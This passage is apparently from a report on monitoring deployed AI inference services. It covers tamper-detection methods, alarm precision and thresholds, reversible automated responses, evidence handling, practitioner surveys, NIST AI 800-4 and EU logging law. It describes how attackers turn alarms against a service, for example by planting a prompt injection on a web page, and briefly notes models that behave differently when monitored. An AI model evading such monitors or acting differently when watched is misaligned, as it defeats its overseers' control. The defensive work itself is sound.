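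| Model Equality Testing | Answers and a reference sample | Under $1 per audit in 2024 | Different, quantized or fine-tuned models | Small changes; the cause |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | $0.14 a year for hourly requests | Small changes since tracking began | Earlier changes; some later-token changes; the cause |
| Token-DiFR | Weights, sampling method and usually seeds | One pass over a few thousand tokens | Quantization, wrong settings, sampling bugs | Rare changes outside the sample |
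| Activation-DiFR | Weights and fingerprints from the server | A few bytes per token or less in most tests | Altered calculations, within a few tokens | Dishonest or faulty sampling |
| Verification against weight theft | Weights, seeds, protected logs and an isolated server | Rerunning a random sample of answers | Answers that could hide stolen data | Theft by other routes; very slow leaks |

An operator who has the weights gets the broadest coverage for the least money by checking signatures at loading and running Token-DiFR regularly. The signature shows that the server started with the right file, and Token-DiFR shows whether the answers are still consistent with it. Log-probability tracking is a useful addition because it is cheap enough to run every minute on every server. A company without the weights has to rely on log probabilities or, where those are unavailable, occasional Model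 Equality Testing.

Combining the methods also helps the operator find where a change occurred. If the files match but the answers have shifted, the operator can load the same files on another GPU of the same type. If the new copy gives the expected answers, the likely causes are damage in the first GPU's memory or an intruder in that server. If both copies give the shifted answers, the operator should check what they share, such as the server software, the configuration and the fixed instructions.

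## How many alarms are real, and what should follow one?

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Take a service that receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each day the detector catches 95 attacks and also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless requests. Alarm precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is therefore

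95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are attacks (the base rate), *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate,

precision = *b* × *t* / (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

People tend to ignore *b* when they judge a test, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the formula to a small computer network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which left ten records. A detector that caught all 20 records would need a false-positive rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of them at the same false-positive rate, precision would fall to 58%.

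In the larger service too, the false-positive rate affects precision far more than the true-positive rate does. Catching all 100 attacks would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 8.7%.

Laboratory results can hide this problem because researchers often test detectors on data with many attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) mentions a test set in which 40% of the examples are attacks. On that set, the detector with 0.9% precision in live use would reach 99.8%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even less informative. A program that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.999% of the service's requests correctly.

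Buyers should also ask what a vendor means by "false alarm rate". Erbacher found papers that use the term for the false-positive rate, for the share of alarms that are false, and for the share of attacks that a detector misses. If a detector on this service catches 95% of attacks and has a "false alarm rate" of 1%, its precision is 0.1% if the vendor means the false-positive rate and 99% if the vendor means the share of alarms that are false.

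### Adding a second check

A second check can remove most of the false alarms, which is why Anthropic and Google follow their low-compute probes with a language model. If the second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alarms remain, and precision rises to about 46%. But the service then misses 14 or 15 attacks a day instead of five.

This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently. A developer would probably measure the 1% on ordinary harmless requests, but the only harmless requests that reach the second check are the 10,000 that the first detector wrongly flagged. Many of these may be hard cases, such as a security engineer's questions about malware, which the second check could also wrongly flag. If it flags 20% of them, 2,000 false alarms remain and precision is only about 4%.

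Related mistakes do less harm when the alarms are true. Suppose the first detector catches 95 of 100 attacks, and the second check would catch 90, missing the same five as the first detector and five others. The second check then keeps 90 of the 95 true alarms, compared with about 86 if the mistakes were independent.

Operators should therefore test the second check on alarms that the first detector raised in live use. The two checks are less likely to be wrong about the same cases if they use different evidence. For example, the first could examine the prompt and the second the account's payment and network records.

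An operator can estimate precision by reviewing a random sample of alarms. Missed attacks are much harder to count. If almost 10 million unflagged requests include five attacks, reviewing 10,000 of those requests at random has only about a 0.5% chance of finding any. Sending test attacks through the live system and counting how many raise an alarm is more practical, although it provides little information about attacks nobody thought to include.

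### Setting the threshold

Erbacher uses a review rate of 12 alerts an hour per analyst, or five minutes each. At that rate, the first detector's 10,095 daily alarms would take about 841 hours to review, or 105 people working eight-hour shifts. Two people could review the 186 that remain after the second check.

Erbacher's own example is more extreme. For a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, Erbacher assumes false alarms on 0.37% of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) and concludes that each shift would need about 37,000 analysts. But this estimate treats every flagged packet as a separate case. If the service's 10,000 false alarms came from 500 accounts, reviewers could examine those accounts instead of each request.

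An alarm is worth raising if

*q* × *C*(miss) > *C*(alarm),

where *q* is the probability that the request is an attack, *C*(miss) is the loss that catching it would prevent, and *C*(alarm) is the cost of handling the alarm, including any inconvenience to the customer. If an alarm costs £5 and a miss costs £1,000, the operator should review anything with at least a 0.5% chance of being an attack.

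Few detectors produce reliable probabilities, so it may be easier to compare thresholds by their effects. The figures below are for an imaginary detector on the same service and assume each alarm costs £5.

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Alarms a day | Cost of each additional attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 60% | 0.001% | 160 | £13 |
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 1,080 | £230 |
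| Medium | 95% | 0.1% | 10,095 | £3,005 |
| Low | 99% | 1% | About 100,100 | About £112,500 |

If a miss costs £1,000, the high threshold is the best of the four. Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches only 15 more attacks, at £3,005 each, even though the medium threshold's alarms cost an average of £531 per attack overall.

The operator may have to choose differently if reviewers don't have enough time. Five people can review 480 alarms a day, fewer than half of the 1,080 that the high threshold produces. The operator can hire more reviewers, add a second check or raise the threshold. Leaving 600 alarms unread every day is worse than any of these, because the backlog grows and an alarm about a real attack may go unread for days.

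The harm from a missed attack also depends on the type of attack, so one threshold won't suit them all. An operator might tolerate some missed jailbreaks on a cooking assistant but investigate every unexpected shell on an inference server.

Too many false alarms also make people careless. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but cited research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. By that standard, even 46% precision is too low. However, someone whose job is sorting alarms may be more patient than a plant operator who must interrupt other work for each one.

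### Responses that are easy to undo

When most alarms are false, the response should be easy to undo. The table starts with the response that is usually easiest to reverse.

| Response | Effect if the alarm is false | How to undo it | Can software do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log more about a client | The operator stores an innocent client's data | Stop, and delete the records | Yes, with a time limit |
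| Slow the client down | Answers take longer | Remove the delay | Yes, with a maximum delay |
| Require verification | A person loses a minute; an automated client may stop working | Waive the check | Yes for people; a reviewer should decide for automated clients |
| Take a server out of rotation | The service has less capacity | Return the server to use | Yes, up to a fixed number of servers |
| Roll back a model | Users lose improvements, and old faults may return | Release the new version again | Yes in a canary release with agreed limits; otherwise a person should decide |
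| Revoke credentials | The customer's service stops | Issue a new key, which the customer has to install | Only with strong evidence, such as a key published online |

Delaying 10,000 harmless requests by two seconds each would add less than six hours of waiting in total. If software instead revoked the key behind every flagged request, it would do so for about 105 harmless requests for each attack. When a stolen key may already be in use, waiting for a person to respond could also do harm. The software can suspend the key for 30 minutes while somebody investigates, which is much easier to reverse than revoking it.

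Removing a server from rotation means the load balancer stops sending it requests. If ten servers each run at 70% of capacity, removing one raises the load on the others to 78%. Removing two raises it to 88%, and removing three leaves no spare capacity. A sensible rule for this service would let software remove one server and require a person's approval for the next.

The official advice on automated responses covers computer security in general. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) distinguishes SIEM products, which collect logs and analyse them for signs of an attack, from SOAR products, which respond automatically by following prewritten playbooks. Agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea co-signed the guidance, according to America's NSA.

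The Australian Signals Directorate gives quarantining systems, blocking traffic and revoking credentials as examples of automated responses. It warns that a badly configured SOAR may mistake normal behaviour for an incident and disrupt the service. It recommends getting log analysis working well first, and considers a SOAR unsuitable for most organisations without an established SIEM and an experienced security team. Security staff should choose which responses to automate, with advice from developers on how those responses could affect the company's products and from lawyers on the legal risks.

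ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a newer standard specifically for AI. The trade publication AI News says it requires operators to analyse logs for drift and gradual changes in behaviour that could indicate a breach. A summary by arc42, *ETSI EN 304 223*, also mentions recovery procedures for attacks specific to AI.

### What evidence to keep

The operator should save evidence before doing anything that could destroy it. A restart, for example, erases the server's memory, which may contain an intruder's program. Taking the server out of rotation without restarting it stops the harm to customers and leaves the evidence in place. If the intruder may still be active, the operator should also cut the server's outside connections.

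For a suspected attack on the server, investigators will need:

- a copy of its memory and lists of its running processes and network connections
- the model files, configuration and software version, with their checksums
- the gateway, server and operating-system logs from before and after the alarm.

After an alarm about a client, the operator should save less: the relevant requests and answers with their identifiers, the account's recent activity, and the anomaly score, threshold and detector version behind the alarm. Without the detector version, the operator may be unable to explain the alarm later. In both cases, the operator should also record each response to the alarm, who or what approved it, and when it ended.

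The Australian Signals Directorate recommends storing logs centrally and protecting them from changes, because some attackers delete logs to hide their tracks. System clocks have to be synchronised, or investigators may put events in the wrong order. In one of the agency's examples, an organisation collects logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, so it can't see what happens on the other two.

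### Alarms that an attacker sets off deliberately

An attacker who knows what triggers an automatic response can turn that response against the service. If the operator suspends any account whose prompts contain a known injection, the attacker can put that injection on a popular web page. Every customer who asks the model to summarise the page then risks suspension. The operator can avoid this by blocking the page instead of the accounts, if the application records where each part of a prompt came from.

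Hardware alarms carry a similar risk. If a valid request can make a server stall, and software removes every stalled server, an attacker could send that request to one server after another until few are left. An attacker may also be able to trigger a rollback by making a new version appear to fail, which would bring back an older version with a flaw they know how to exploit.

An attacker can also set off alarms to keep reviewers busy. If somebody opened 500 accounts and sent one suspicious prompt from each, the five reviewers who can handle 480 alarms a day would have no time for anything else. Grouping alarms by prompt, payment method or network address would help. Axelsson cites old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are more used to false alarms.

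Operators can reduce these risks by limiting how many clients or servers a playbook may affect in an hour. Each automatic restriction should expire unless a person renews it. If a playbook reaches its limit, the operator should treat this as a separate alarm, because either the detector has failed or somebody is manipulating it.

### What practitioners do

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 people in 11 countries who work with machine learning. The researchers recruited 63 through social media and direct messages, and 28 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Over a third of all respondents lived in Pakistan, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer.

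Of the 91 respondents, 77% said they monitored their systems in production: 47% used automated methods, 19% manual ones, 9% user feedback and 2% a mixture. The share among all practitioners may be lower, since people who monitor their systems are probably more willing to answer questions about it. The paper cites a survey of 188 practitioners which found that most production models are not monitored.

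The respondents were slow to deal with problems:

| Time to find and fix a problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than a day | 16% |
| One to two days | 44% |
| Three to five days | 23% |
| One week | 4% |
| More than a week | 12% |

These are respondents' own estimates for problems of every kind, including falling accuracy, so a security team might deal with an attack faster. But an attacker could do a lot of damage even in a day.

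About a third of the respondents described difficulties with monitoring, including false alarms, alert fatigue and choosing thresholds. For security problems, respondents reported using input filtering, rate limits, key rotation and access controls, most of which an operator can set up before an attack.

The later literature review by Naveed and colleagues found that software does much of the detection, while people still do much of the investigation and response. It also found little evidence on how well monitoring works. Of 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine reported tests in live production.

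### NIST AI 800-4 and the missing plan

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a broader study of monitoring, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), as NIST AI 800-4. It is based on three workshops, held in April and May 2025, and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 participants, which adds up to 216, although the text also gives the total as over 250.

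The study divides monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended
- **Operations:** whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure
- **Human factors:** whether people find the system clear and its answers good
- **Security:** whether attackers can compromise or misuse it
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws and other rules
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether its wider effects are good for people.

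The study's short section on security discusses only deceptive behaviour as a challenge specific to security. This is when a model acts differently because it detects monitoring. The section refers readers to an earlier one for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities, but gives no procedure for detecting model extraction or an intruder on an inference server. The study was meant to collect problems rather than solve them, so an operator can't use it as a manual.

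One workshop participant complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who was responsible for fixing incidents and where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software flaw. Rao and colleagues recorded these comments in notes and did not count how many participants agreed. But the complaint is consistent with the survey respondents' slow repairs, and an operator can easily address it by writing a plan for each type of alarm.

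For a server that starts failing its golden requests, the plan could be:

1. Software repeats the requests on that server and on a healthy one with the same hardware and load.
2. If only the first server fails, software takes it out of rotation without restarting it and alerts the engineer on duty.
3. Within 15 minutes, the engineer saves the evidence and compares the model files with the approved copy.
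4. If the files differ or an unfamiliar process is running, the security team takes over, suspends the server's credentials and checks the other servers.
5. If nothing suggests an intruder, the engineer tests the hardware and recent software changes.
6. The server returns to service only after it passes the golden requests and a named person approves.

If the healthy server fails as well, the plan should have the engineer check whatever the two servers share, such as a new model version. A practice run with a deliberately broken server will show whether the 15 minutes are realistic.

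### Logging and privacy

The records most useful to an investigation can also do the most harm if they leak. A log of complete prompts preserves whatever people tell a language model about their health, work and families. Removing names may not be enough to hide who they are. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of an AI agent's actions could help an outsider identify its user.

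An operator could store just counts, timings and account identifiers for most requests, and save the complete text only when a detector raises an alarm. In the example at the start of this section, the operator would save the text of about 0.1% of requests. More than 99% of those would be harmless, so the saved records need protection too. The operator could run the second check immediately and delete the text of any request it clears, which would leave 186 records a day instead of 10,095.

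An operator that keeps so little could miss some attacks, such as model extraction, that may become visible only after weeks of prompts that raised no alarm at the time. It could keep hashes or topic summaries instead of the text, though summaries can still reveal sensitive subjects. Strict privacy can also make faults harder to investigate, as Anthropic found in 2025.

Sharing logs with another company is even harder. According to a source that Rao and colleagues quote, the law may forbid sharing personal data without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent it. But companies can often share the address of a malicious server or a hash of a harmful file without revealing any conversations.

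### Legal duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a bank's fraud model would not normally be high-risk on that ground. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that provide or use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months, subject to data-protection law.

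Providers must monitor their high-risk systems after release and normally report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. Companies that use the systems must also monitor them and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to report serious incidents and keep their models adequately secure.

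The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already applies to the logs and to breaches. If an intruder obtains personal data, the company responsible for the data normally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator. About 40% of the survey's respondents said they needed at least three days to find and fix a problem, so many companies would have to report a breach before they had fixed the problem.
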